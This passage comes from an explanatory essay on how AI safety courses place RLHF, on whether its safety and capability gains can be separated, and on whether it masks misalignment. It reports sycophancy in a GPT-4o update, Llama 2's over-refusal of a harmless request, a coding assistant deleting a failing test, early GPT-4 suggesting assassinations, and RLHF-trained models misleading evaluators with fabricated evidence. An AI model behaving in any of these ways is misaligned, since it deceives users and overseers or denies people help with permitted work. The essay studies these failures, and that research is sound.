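The lecture ends with ways of aligning a model without changing its parameters. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and the system outputs the one with the highest reward. Wang suggests using a safety score as the reward. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either answer from the earlier pair, A with a score of 2.0 and B with 1.0. Best-of-two outputs A unless both attempts are B, so it outputs A 75% of the time, and best-of-four does so 94% of the time. Wang cites a result that best-of-N sampling gets close to the best possible trade-off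 between raising the reward and staying near the original model. With a reward for clear summaries instead of the safety score, the same procedure would pick better summaries.

Students therefore get an accurate one-line account of what the method is for and a derivation that supports it. The slides don't cover Habryka and Christiano's dispute over whether the commercial gain outweighs the safety gain. Most of Wang's remaining weeks cover attacks on models, poisoned training data, privacy and watermarks, with one lecture on existential threats. For a course like that, it is probably about right to spend one class on post-training to prepare students for the lecture on jailbreaking two weeks later.

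### Harvard's training week

Barak also put RLHF in a week about how developers build models. The required reading included InstructGPT, Constitutional AI and two papers from the Chinese company DeepSeek on mathematical reasoning, where the reward comes from checkable answers. The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues and the 2019 paper by Ziegler and colleagues were only further resources. Students read about RLHF as it entered products and could easily miss its origin in safety research.

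Justin Chen, a doctoral student at MIT, outlined the lecture in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 2 Modern LLM Training*. He presents the stages of training as one mechanism for making some tokens more likely, with developers using examples in fine-tuning and rewards in reinforcement learning. Training on checkable answers can run at a much larger scale because nobody has to pay human raters.

Chen waits until near the end of the lecture to describe supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as the main tools for enforcing safety. Developers originally used them to make models refuse harmful requests, and newer models try to give a safe answer where older ones would have refused outright. Chen's example is deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which developers fine-tune a model on examples of applying a written safety specification, then reward it for how well it applies the specification. So the lecture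 covers both purposes, but students learn the training methods first and then safety as an application of them, the same order Lambert uses.

For that week's experiment, Barak planned to use the policy-gradient formula to choose an opening line for a prompt. The line would read "You are X", with X drawn from 10,000 notable people, and the algorithm would learn which names raised benchmark scores. According to Chen, the students used reinforcement learning to find prompts that produced more coherent or more aligned text. Changing the reward from benchmark scores to aligned text turns a capabilities exercise into an alignment one, and most of the code can stay the same.

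Barak gave the wider dispute its own session. In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, written for prospective students, he asks whether capabilities and safety are in tension, and which safety methods get better or worse as capabilities improve. Harvard's schedule lists a class called "Capabilities vs. Safety" on 16 October, five weeks after the one on training. Barak wrote in *Learnings from AI safety course so far* that he decided to move material on responsible scaling and catastrophic risks to that date when an earlier class overran, which left less time for the dispute. Harvard's students were still better served than BlueDot's, whose core readings leave out the capability objection, but they had to connect the October discussion to RLHF themselves.

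The graded work was much more clearly about safety than the title of the RLHF week. To apply for a place, students reproduced a result on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more widely. According to *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, by head teaching assistant Roy Rinberg, about 70 students each recreated one of five safety papers with a small variation, then together produced about 23 final projects. One group, in a post listed under LessWrong's *CS 2881r* tag, compared how system prompts and post-training affect results on safety benchmarks. Students would have spent far more hours testing whether models behave badly than making them more useful.

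### Several answers at Stanford and Toronto

CS120 covers this material in two lectures, "Reward Functions, Alignment, and Human Preferences" and "Encoding Human Preferences in AI". Stanford (2024) used the same titles the year before. Both titles describe the problem of putting what people want into a form a machine can learn from, and neither names RLHF or any other technique. *Starting thoughts on RLHF*, written by a reader working through the first lecture's reading list, discusses the survey by Casper and colleagues, so students probably read about RLHF and its limits in the same week.

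CS120 also covers social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, which BlueDot and MIT's reading group largely skip. A guest spoke on social choice theory for engineers two weeks after the preference lectures. The subject is relevant to RLHF because a reward model trained on raters who disagree combines their preferences, usually without anyone choosing the rule for doing so. Grosse planned to cover the same connection at Toronto.

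Stanford's reinforcement learning course, CS224R, gives a different account of RLHF. The 2025 lecture on it, headed "From Language Models to Assistants", shows a model completing a sentence about where Stanford University is located. It then presents instruction fine-tuning, followed by optimising for human preferences, as the way to get from there to a system like ChatGPT. Here RLHF closes the gap between a text predictor and a useful assistant, whereas in CS120 the gap is between what people want and what a reward function can express.

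Three lecturers at Toronto have each placed RLHF differently. Grosse spent roughly the first half of his course on idealised models of powerful AI, including perfect planners, because these models allow precise statements about systems that don't exist yet. He taught RLHF in the second half, with other practical techniques for language models such as interpretability and scalable oversight. Students learned what could go wrong with a very capable agent before they learned how companies train chatbots, the reverse of Harvard's order.

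A year later Chris Maddison, in the same department, separated alignment from safety. In *Safety* (2025), he told his machine learning class that they had so far discussed alignment only "in a narrow setting", where the goal was to match people's preferences or optimal behaviour. He said that the field of AI safety studies cases where we don't trust our preferences, or can't test a model without causing harm. Maddison's account treats RLHF as alignment work, but leaves much of what worries safety researchers outside it. An alignment lecture at the University of Toronto had also presented the fundamental challenges from Casper and colleagues' survey.

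In the Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, scheduled for September to December 2026, the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich puts RLHF in a week called "LLM training stages", between deep learning theory and jailbreaking. He suggests Hendrycks's textbook as reading, along with Grosse's and Barak's lecture notes from similar courses. Between them, these three sources present RLHF as a side effect to avoid, an alignment technique and a stage of training.

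### A remedy or a production method

The French textbook introduces RLHF through the problem it is meant to solve. *AI Safety 101 : Reward Misspecification*, which appears to be an earlier version of the chapter, starts with reward functions, then covers Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it) and the difficulty of specifying a reward. Readers have to think about how to write a reward function for a backflip before they meet RLHF. *Learning from feedback* then offers the 900 human comparisons from 2017 as a solution, and explains that a diner can tell whether a dish is well cooked without being able to cook, and a chef can learn from the diner's verdicts. MIT's reading group, MAIA, also places RLHF under outer alignment, but the textbook explains more about what the feedback replaces.

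It then spends several pages on limitations and withdraws the label. It recommends calling a model "instruction-tuned" instead, because training on feedback addresses at best a superficial kind of outer alignment and may do nothing for inner alignment. The caution is reasonable, but "instruction-tuned" is also inaccurate. Bai and colleagues trained a model to be harmless as well as helpful, and a model that learns to refuse a bank robber's request has become worse at following instructions. "Trained on human preferences" would be longer but more accurate.

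The textbook is less convincing when it turns to direct preference optimisation. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that giving an AI a numerical objective that stays safe under heavy optimisation may be harder than alignment itself. The textbook suggests that direct preference optimisation could bypass this difficulty, since developers never build a separate reward model. But a reward is still there. Reversing the exact solution to RLHF's last stage gives

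$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. It is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and training takes a model from writing A and B equally often to writing A 73% of the time. The implied gap in reward is $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or 1.0, the gap that an explicit reward model would have supplied. If the comparisons mislead, the model learns the wrong gap either way. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, notes that methods of this kind over-optimise too.

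Lambert's own book introduces RLHF as a crucial tool for building the latest machine learning systems and describes how the field grew from it into post-training as a whole. *Lecture 1* of his course opens with what a language model is, whereas Wang opened with Asimov. The lectures cover reward models, reinforcement learning, reasoning models, synthetic data and evaluation, and none has safety in its title. The book's closing chapters cover tool use and training a model's character, while the French textbook ends by warning about deception.

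However, Lambert devotes all of *Lecture 9* to RLHF's failures. He describes an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgement, because asking real people during training would have cost too much. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its scores and then optimised a policy against the small ones. The small models' scores for the policy kept rising, while the large model's scores rose and then fell. With larger versions of the small models, the decline came later and was gentler. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples. Here the policy does get better at what the reward model measures, but that measure no longer matches what people want.

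His example from a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025 and withdrew three days later. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, the model called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which overpowered the other rewards. Offline tests looked good and users in trials preferred the update. Some expert testers thought it felt off, but none of OpenAI's pre-release evaluations tracked flattery.

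Both books discuss flattery but interpret it differently. The French textbook groups it with models saying they don't want to be shut down, and treats both as part of a trend towards instrumental convergence. Lambert thinks developers optimised a proxy too hard, and his next lecture covers regularisation, the penalties that keep a model near its starting point. The GPT-4o episode supports Lambert's account, because thumbs-up ratings explain the flattery without any further goal. The episode provides little evidence about the shutdown behaviour, for which the textbook relies largely on what models say. A lecturer should present that as weaker evidence than what models do.

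### "Too much RLHF"

In 2023 people often mocked chatbots for refusing harmless requests. Lambert's example is Llama 2 Chat, which a user asked how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program). The model declined on ethical grounds to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". People usually blamed too much RLHF, but Lambert thinks the cause was that developers were overly cautious and safety was one of the few things they could really steer with RLHF at the time. He considers the refusals a fault of that period, not a limit of the algorithm, and adds that the story faded quickly.

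He is right that the loss function contains no preference for refusing. Mu and colleagues found that raters without precise instructions can make a model too cautious, and that better instructions help. But caution alone doesn't explain the Linux reply, since even a very timid company would not have asked its raters to protect computer processes. The model had apparently learned to react to the word "kill". Casper and colleagues describe this kind of error, in which a reward model or policy goes wrong on unfamiliar requests. Cautious data probably made it more common. A class could use the example to separate a developer's choice of policy from a model's failure to learn that policy. Researchers have since built XSTest to measure exaggerated refusals.

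The "bad reputation" in Lambert's lecture title refers mostly to a complaint many practitioners made around 2023, that RLHF was "just style", a way of adding headings and a friendly tone to knowledge the base model already had. Lambert answers that style has value for readers and that well-run preference training also improves skills such as mathematics and coding. A lecturer who assigns Lambert for balance should know that he is defending RLHF against people who thought it added too little capability, while Habryka and other critics in the safety community object that it adds too much.

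### What seems to drive the differences

Course designers seldom explain why they put RLHF where they do, so what follows is inference, except where Barak comments on his own position. His syllabus lists his OpenAI job as a potential conflict of interest. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, he adds that he finds it easier to get speakers from the company and knows topics such as deliberative alignment and the Model Spec more deeply. The course covers both topics, and OpenAI staff taught the classes on content policies and economic impacts. He also invited speakers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Apollo Research.

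A commenter on Rinberg's account worried that closeness to OpenAI would lead such courses to dismiss dangers like AI systems that improve themselves. Harvard's course had a whole session on that subject, so the worry could only apply to how the session treated it. An instructor's employer doesn't predict whether a course puts RLHF under alignment or training, and it seems to influence the examples more than that choice. Grosse, who is on Anthropic's Alignment Science team according to his current home page, taught RLHF as an alignment technique, while Barak taught it as a stage of training.

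The subject of the course probably matters more. Stanford's safety course and its reinforcement learning course gave RLHF different purposes in the same year, and Toronto's three lecturers each gave it a different one. A reinforcement learning lecturer needs a striking application for the algorithms, and ChatGPT is an obvious one. Lambert, the Tülu 3 paper's lead author, has the perspective of someone who builds models.

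How a course or textbook places RLHF also seems to depend on whether students write code. Barak, Wang and Lambert all organise the material by training stage, the order in which a programmer needs it. CS120 accepts literature reviews and policy recommendations as final projects, and both it and the French textbook start from the difficulty of stating what people want. ARENA, which trains research engineers for AI safety work, has students implement RLHF at the end of its reinforcement learning chapter by adapting the algorithm they have just written to a small language model. This placement suggests that ARENA values RLHF as engineering practice, much as Christiano did when he argued that alignment researchers need experience of making things work. But writing code needn't push a course towards capabilities. Harvard's entrance homework, for example, was a programming task in which students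 had to produce a badly behaved model.

Where a course places RLHF also depends on whether it is about future systems or current products. Grosse wanted students to reason about AI that didn't yet exist, so the course could cover today's training methods later. Wang's students had to attack and defend models that companies already sell, so they needed to know early how those models were made. Barak tried to cover both by asking whether each safety method would work better or worse as models grow. The answer for RLHF is mixed, because larger models lose less ability when trained with it but also take on tasks that human raters are bad at judging.

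## Can the safety gain from RLHF be separated from the capability gain?

A lecturer could label RLHF quite easily if someone had measured its effects on the safety and capability of the same model and found one gain without the other. Researchers have made several attempts, but their results depend a good deal on how they define alignment and capabilities.

### What the definitions decide in advance

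If "capabilities" means anything that makes an AI system more useful to whoever has it, then every gain in alignment is also a gain in capabilities, because people prefer a system that tries to do what they want. Some capability gains don't improve alignment. Faster chips, for example, make AI more useful without changing what any system tries to do. Under this definition, alignment is a small subset of capabilities, and nobody could separate RLHF's alignment gain from its capability gain even in principle.

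The definition of alignment can also make safety gains hard to separate from capability gains. If a system is aligned when it does what its programmers intend, a chess program that wins more games is better aligned, and so is a language model that gives better answers because its developers spent more on computing. Defining an aligned system as one that tries to do what its programmers intend removes this problem, because a chess program that tries to win and loses is then aligned but weak. Usefulness doesn't prove alignment, since a competent system with no concern for its owner's aims could be very profitable while the owner kept it under control.

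*Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, a guide for researchers interested in both, uses working definitions that overlap. It counts improving performance on existing tasks as capabilities work and making systems reliable as alignment work. A more reliable model will usually perform better on existing tasks, so work that improves reliability will usually count as both. RLHF is the guide's most prominent example of alignment work that also improves capabilities.

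Under the narrower definition, RLHF can improve alignment without adding knowledge or skill. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories. InstructGPT, the same model after further training, wrote the story, although more than 96% of its training data was in English. The researchers chose the prompt to illustrate this difference, and they note that GPT-3 can do such tasks with more careful prompting. The training therefore seems mostly to have changed how the model responded to the request.

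A model can become better aligned with users without becoming safer. When both were told to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT produced more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size, presumably because it was better at following the instruction.

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and their co-authors list the usual arguments about whether alignment is a separate subject. Those who think it is say that alignment concerns "aimability", or how easily someone can direct a system towards a goal. Critics reply that people prefer intelligent assistants, so training on preferences between more and less competent answers makes a model more competent. They add that satisfying human preferences completely would require building AGI. Another complaint is that the preferences are mostly about tasks such as code completion and copy-editing, which makes the work "business alignment".

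Ren and his co-authors call all these arguments dubious and want measurements instead. They are right that verbal arguments can't establish how large RLHF's effect on capability is. But measuring it still requires definitions, because someone has to decide which tests count as measuring capability.

### InstructGPT in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT by further training GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Their contractors compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time.

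The small InstructGPT model very probably contained less knowledge than the large GPT-3 model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, though the larger versions improved on GPT-3. The contractors mainly preferred a model that followed instructions.

The researchers also tested how much of the difference a good prompt could remove. Two of them spent an hour each looking for an opening text that would get GPT-3 to follow instructions, and the team used the one that earned the highest score from the reward model. Against GPT-3 with this opening, InstructGPT won 71% of comparisons. In the preference formula, an 85% win rate corresponds to a gap in score of

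$$\log\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.73$$

and a 71% win rate to a gap of 0.90. If the contractors' choices fit the formula, an hour of prompting closed nearly half the gap, and a better prompt might have closed more. At least that part of the gain came from abilities GPT-3 already had. The rest could be new skill, a style that the contractors liked, or old abilities that are harder to bring out.

The safety results were uneven. On tasks that relied only on a given text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did no better when it didn't. It also did no better on tests of social bias. Low toxicity and human preference did not go together in the toxicity test. The least toxic model had only supervised fine-tuning, and raters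 liked its text least, although the researchers suspected that it was simply writing very short or broken replies.

RLHF also made GPT-3 worse at some things. Its scores fell on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax and worried that a high tax would encourage developers to use unaligned models. Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during the reinforcement learning stage. They added a third term to the usual objective:

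$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}\right) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\log \pi(z)\right]$$

Here $z$ is a piece of pretraining text, and the new term rewards the model for still predicting such text well. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets the term's weight, and setting it to zero gives the standard formula.

The change reduced the losses on all four tests without making the contractors like the model less. The new model beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on SQuAD, DROP and translation. Increasing $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the starting model, sharply reduced the reward and never fully restored the scores on the reading tests. A model can therefore lose more or less ability for the same gain in preference, depending on how its developers train it. This is evidence that training a model to follow instructions doesn't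 inevitably cause the loss.

RLHF also took little computing power. Training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), less than 2% of the 3,640 used for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending on alignment was more cost-effective at the time than spending on larger models. A safety researcher could cite this conclusion to argue that alignment is affordable, and a product manager could cite it to argue that RLHF is the cheapest way to improve the product.

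### Why size matters

Anthropic studied the same tax across a wider range of model sizes. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) found that the benefits of modest interventions grew with model size and that large models didn't lose performance. Four months later, Bai and colleagues ran the full RLHF pipeline on models of up to 52 billion parameters and averaged their accuracy on seven standard tests of knowledge, common sense and language.

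The small models performed worse after RLHF, a loss the researchers called a severe "alignment tax." The 13- and 52-billion-parameter models got better at answering questions without examples, but did about as well as before when the prompt included worked examples. A worked example shows a base model what kind of answer the tester wants. If RLHF helps only when examples are missing, it probably does much the same thing as the examples.

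The results on programming fit this reading. Bai and colleagues took models already trained on Python code and gave them RLHF on ordinary conversation, with almost no code in the feedback. The small models got worse at writing working functions, and the large ones improved modestly. A base code model with a couple of coding examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model. When the researchers put faulty code in the prompt, which usually makes a model write worse code, RLHF did not reduce the effect.

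However, the feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better than small ones. Bai and colleagues also warned that alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. Similarly, a student in a class who runs RLHF on a model small enough for a laptop may well see it become less capable, and could easily conclude that making a model safer always has this effect.

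Anthropic came closer to isolating a safety gain by collecting separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the harmlessness data to helpfulness training made models far harder to provoke into bad behaviour without making them much less helpful.

An earlier version of the models responded to any expression of displeasure by recommending therapy. Refusing is easier to learn than helping, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request and say it can't answer. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem.

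The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness also shrank as models grew. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times as much weight in training the reward model, a 13-million-parameter model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while a 52-billion-parameter model lost 1.5%.

The same paper includes a safety method that doesn't change the chatbot, so it can't make the chatbot more capable. The method is a detector that flags any request whose internal representation in the model is unlike those of ordinary requests for help. Without having seen any harmful requests, the best version ranked a harmful request as more unusual than a harmless one about 85% of the time, and ten harmful examples raised this to 94%. However, the detector may also block harmless requests that happen to be unusual.

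### One capability score for many models

InstructGPT and Anthropic's experiments compare a model before and after training, while *Safetywashing* compares many finished models with one another. The title refers to presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety.

The researchers first gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning, common sense and mathematics, and arranged the results in a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they reduced each row to one number by principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. For model $i$, with rescaled scores $B_{ij}$ and weights $w_j$, the capability score is

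$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij}$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. The researchers did the same for 27 base models, where it captured 78.3%.

The last step is to rank the models by capability score, rank them again on a safety test, and compute how closely the rankings agree (the Spearman correlation). If $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are $n$ models, the correlation is

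$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Suppose five models ranked first to fifth on capability come second, first, third, fifth and fourth on safety, respectively. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so the rank correlation $\rho$ is $1 - 24/120$, or 80%. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. The researchers treated anything below 40% as low.

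They scored every test so that a higher number meant a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability, chat models |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Quality of replies in 80 conversations, as judged by a language model | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Which of two anonymous models people vote for | 62.1% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
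| Human-written jailbreaks | Resistance to prompts that try to get around refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The paper measures alignment with human preferences using MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. The 12 capability tests have an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the preference measures behave much like additional capability tests. The paper concludes that a company could raise its "alignment" scores just by training a larger model. That conclusion is well supported, and it should worry anyone teaching a course that treats rising chatbot ratings as evidence of safety. It also applies to GPQA and QuALITY, two question sets used to study scalable oversight, whose correlations with capabilities are 77.7% and 88.8%.

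The correlation is much weaker evidence about RLHF itself. All 26 chat models had been through some kind of instruction tuning, and the calculation doesn't account for how much of it was preference training. Including both the smallest InstructGPT and the original GPT-3 would have lowered the correlation, because people preferred InstructGPT even though it was far less capable. A high correlation among models with broadly similar training shows that the more capable ones win more votes, but not what the training added to any of them.

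Several of the same researchers discussed such limits in a forum post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024). A reader pointed out that newer models are usually more capable and have also had more safety training, which could produce a correlation on its own. One of the researchers agreed that the correlations don't show causation and depend on which models and tests one picks, and said the method makes most sense within a single class of models. He had expected RLHF to tie truthfulness and low toxicity to capabilities. Base and chat models did have different correlations, but the differences were smaller and less consistent than he expected. On MT-Bench, the correlation was 64.2% for base models and 78.7% for chat models.

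The post also suggests that a high correlation with capabilities can be good. adamk and colleagues want researchers to leave problems that scaling will solve to capabilities teams, and to work on those that will persist. But their ideal is a training method that ties as many safety properties as possible to capabilities, so that models become safer as they improve. If RLHF had done this for following instructions, the 78.7% correlation would be a sign of its success, though it could also be a reason to stop research on that problem.

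### Rewards that a program can check

Much of the recent gain in reasoning and coding has come from reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which InstructGPT's training did not include. Lambert argued in a February 2025 talk that this kind of reinforcement learning was a far bigger deal than the arrival of RLHF.

Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how post-training recipes have changed since 2022. In 2022 and 2023 developers followed InstructGPT's three steps. In 2024 open recipes such as Tülu 3 used supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers, while companies that kept their recipes private used many stages of RLHF. In 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which made large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning central. By 2026 some developers were training many specialist models, then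 having a single model learn from all of them. Lambert and Timbers think recipes changed more in the last year than in the three before it.

Human preferences have therefore gone from providing the whole reward to being one source among several. The survey describes the order of the stages, but companies seldom publish what share of their computing goes to each. The newest recipes listed in Interconnects, Lambert's newsletter, are for MiMo Flash, DeepSeek V4, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.6. All four models come from Chinese developers that release their models' parameters, so the recipes may not be typical of OpenAI or Anthropic. Preferences still mattered at OpenAI in April 2025, when a new reward based on users' ratings was enough to make GPT-4o flatter its users.

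A learned reward model may give a high score to a wrong proof that is well written. When a program checks the final answer instead, its score doesn't depend on the writing, so the model can earn more only by getting more answers right or by exploiting flaws in the program. A viewer of Lambert's course suggested that developers who use checkable answers often leave out the penalty for drifting from the starting model because a checkable reward is the truth itself, while a learned reward model is only a proxy and so invites over-optimisation. This explanation overstates how reliable the programs are, because code can pass every test and still not do what its user needs.

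Without the penalty on drift, a model can move much further from where it started. Bai and colleagues asked whether RLHF teaches new skills or only concentrates a model on things it already does, and called the question subtle and perhaps ill-defined. They tentatively linked concentration alone to the stage of training in which reward rises in proportion to the square root of the drift. Nobody has established this as a test, but if the link roughly holds, long training with no limit on drift has more room to add skills than the light training used for assistants in 2022.

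This change weakens the case for calling RLHF either capabilities training or alignment work. A lecturer who calls it capabilities training can still argue that it makes products more pleasant and easier to sell, and that ChatGPT has already hastened investment, but it is harder to attribute the newest gains in mathematics and coding to RLHF. A lecturer who calls it alignment work has a cleaner example, since preference training now affects manner, refusals and character relatively more than problem-solving. But RLHF also explains less of how a current model behaves. For example, a coding assistant that deletes a failing test in order to pass may have learned to do so from a reward that no human rater saw.

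### An exercise with three datasets

A teacher can have students apply both definitions to three small sets of preference pairs. One pair from each is enough to start.

- **Refusals.** Someone asks for an email that impersonates a bank and collects passwords. The rater prefers a refusal to a convincing email.
- **Summaries.** Someone asks what a tenancy agreement says. The rater prefers a short summary that mentions the fee for leaving early to a long one that buries it.
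- **Honest uncertainty.** Someone asks what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. The rater prefers a reply that the pumpkin will almost certainly burst, though how far the pieces fly depends on the speed, to a reply that nobody can predict the result.

Students sort each dataset twice, first defining capabilities as usefulness, then defining alignment as trying to do what people intend. They then name a measurement that could prove them wrong.

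| Dataset | Capabilities as usefulness | Alignment as trying | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Capability for the company, a loss for the user who asked | Alignment with the developer, against the user | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and general knowledge |
| Summaries | Capability | Alignment if the model could already write them, otherwise capability | The trained model against the base model with examples in its prompt |
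| Honest uncertainty | Capability, since users can rely on the answers | Alignment if the model reports doubts it already had, capability if it is right more often | Calibration and accuracy, separately |

To classify a refusal as aligned or misaligned, students have to say whose intentions count. Ouyang and colleagues changed their answer between stages. Their contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A student who defines alignment by the user's wishes has to call a refusal misaligned, which usually persuades the class that the definition needs the words "designers or users" and a rule for when the two disagree.

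For summaries, whether the gain from RLHF counts as capability depends on what the model could do before training. Suppose readers accept 30% of a base model's summaries when the prompt has no examples, 65% when it has five, and 70% after preference training. Training raised the figure by 40 points, but examples alone raised it by 35, so at most 5 points are evidence of new skill. If the examples had raised it only to 35%, students would have good reason to call training on the same dataset capabilities training.

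Asked what happens when a cannonball is fired at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT mistakenly replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this was because they had told contractors to reward humility. A dataset called "honest uncertainty" can therefore teach a model to sound unsure. Bai and colleagues did not expect RLHF to be the best route to honesty, since raters stop penalising errors that are too subtle for them to notice. *Safetywashing* reports that calibration error was on average 11.5% higher in chat models than in base models.

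The choice of metric can also mislead students. Suppose one model assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, and another assigns 95% and is right 95% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is zero. The Brier score, a common alternative in which lower is better, adds a term that depends on how often the model is right. Here that term is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy, which gives 0.21 for the first model and about 0.05 for the second. Across the chat models in *Safetywashing*, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error had only a 20.1% correlation. Students who report only the Brier score may mistake a gain in knowledge for a gain in honesty.

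## Does RLHF hide misalignment?

Measuring RLHF's safety gain assumes that the gain is real, which some safety researchers doubt. Raters can only penalise faults they notice, so a bad reply that looks good earns the same reward as a good one. These researchers argue that RLHF masks misalignment by removing the faults people can see while leaving the hidden faults and their cause, so people end up trusting the model too much.

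The argument combines two claims, that RLHF leaves hidden faults in models and that people put too much trust in models trained with it. Either could be true without the other. A developer might know about the faults and stay careful, or might too readily trust a model that training did improve.

Suppose a model gives 20 bad replies in every 100 and raters notice 15 of them. If RLHF removes those 15, the model is much safer, but 5 bad replies remain and raters see no faults. Anyone who had learned to expect one hidden fault for every three visible ones would now expect none. In a worse version of this problem, RLHF also makes hidden faults more common, because replies that fool raters score well. Finding faults that survive RLHF is enough to show the milder version, but showing the worse one requires evidence that RLHF made a model better at fooling people.

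It can also be hard to say what the "cause" of a model's bad behaviour is. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI gave GPT-4 a round of RLHF for helpfulness before a round for harmlessness. When a tester of the early version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, by name. The early model may simply have done whatever its users asked, in which case teaching it to refuse such users corrected the fault. But if it had some harmful aim of its own, the refusals might only have covered it up, and the finished model could pass the same tests either way.

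### Wrong answers that convince people

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people, using human evaluators and two tasks with known answers. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed all of about 34 tests.

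The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for each task, then ran reinforcement learning. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and one on votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. This reward agreed with human verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with one another.

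The final evaluation used 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they approved |
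|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it isolates how convincing the wrong answers were. In the first row, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65% after.

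Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which helped evaluators spot its wrong answers. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more plausible. In one case it made up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The corresponding program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the evaluator's first one.

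The researchers ruled out some simpler explanations. The evaluators weren't being lazy, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity, which had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. It did little better than chance on the RLHF model.

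### What the re-examination changes

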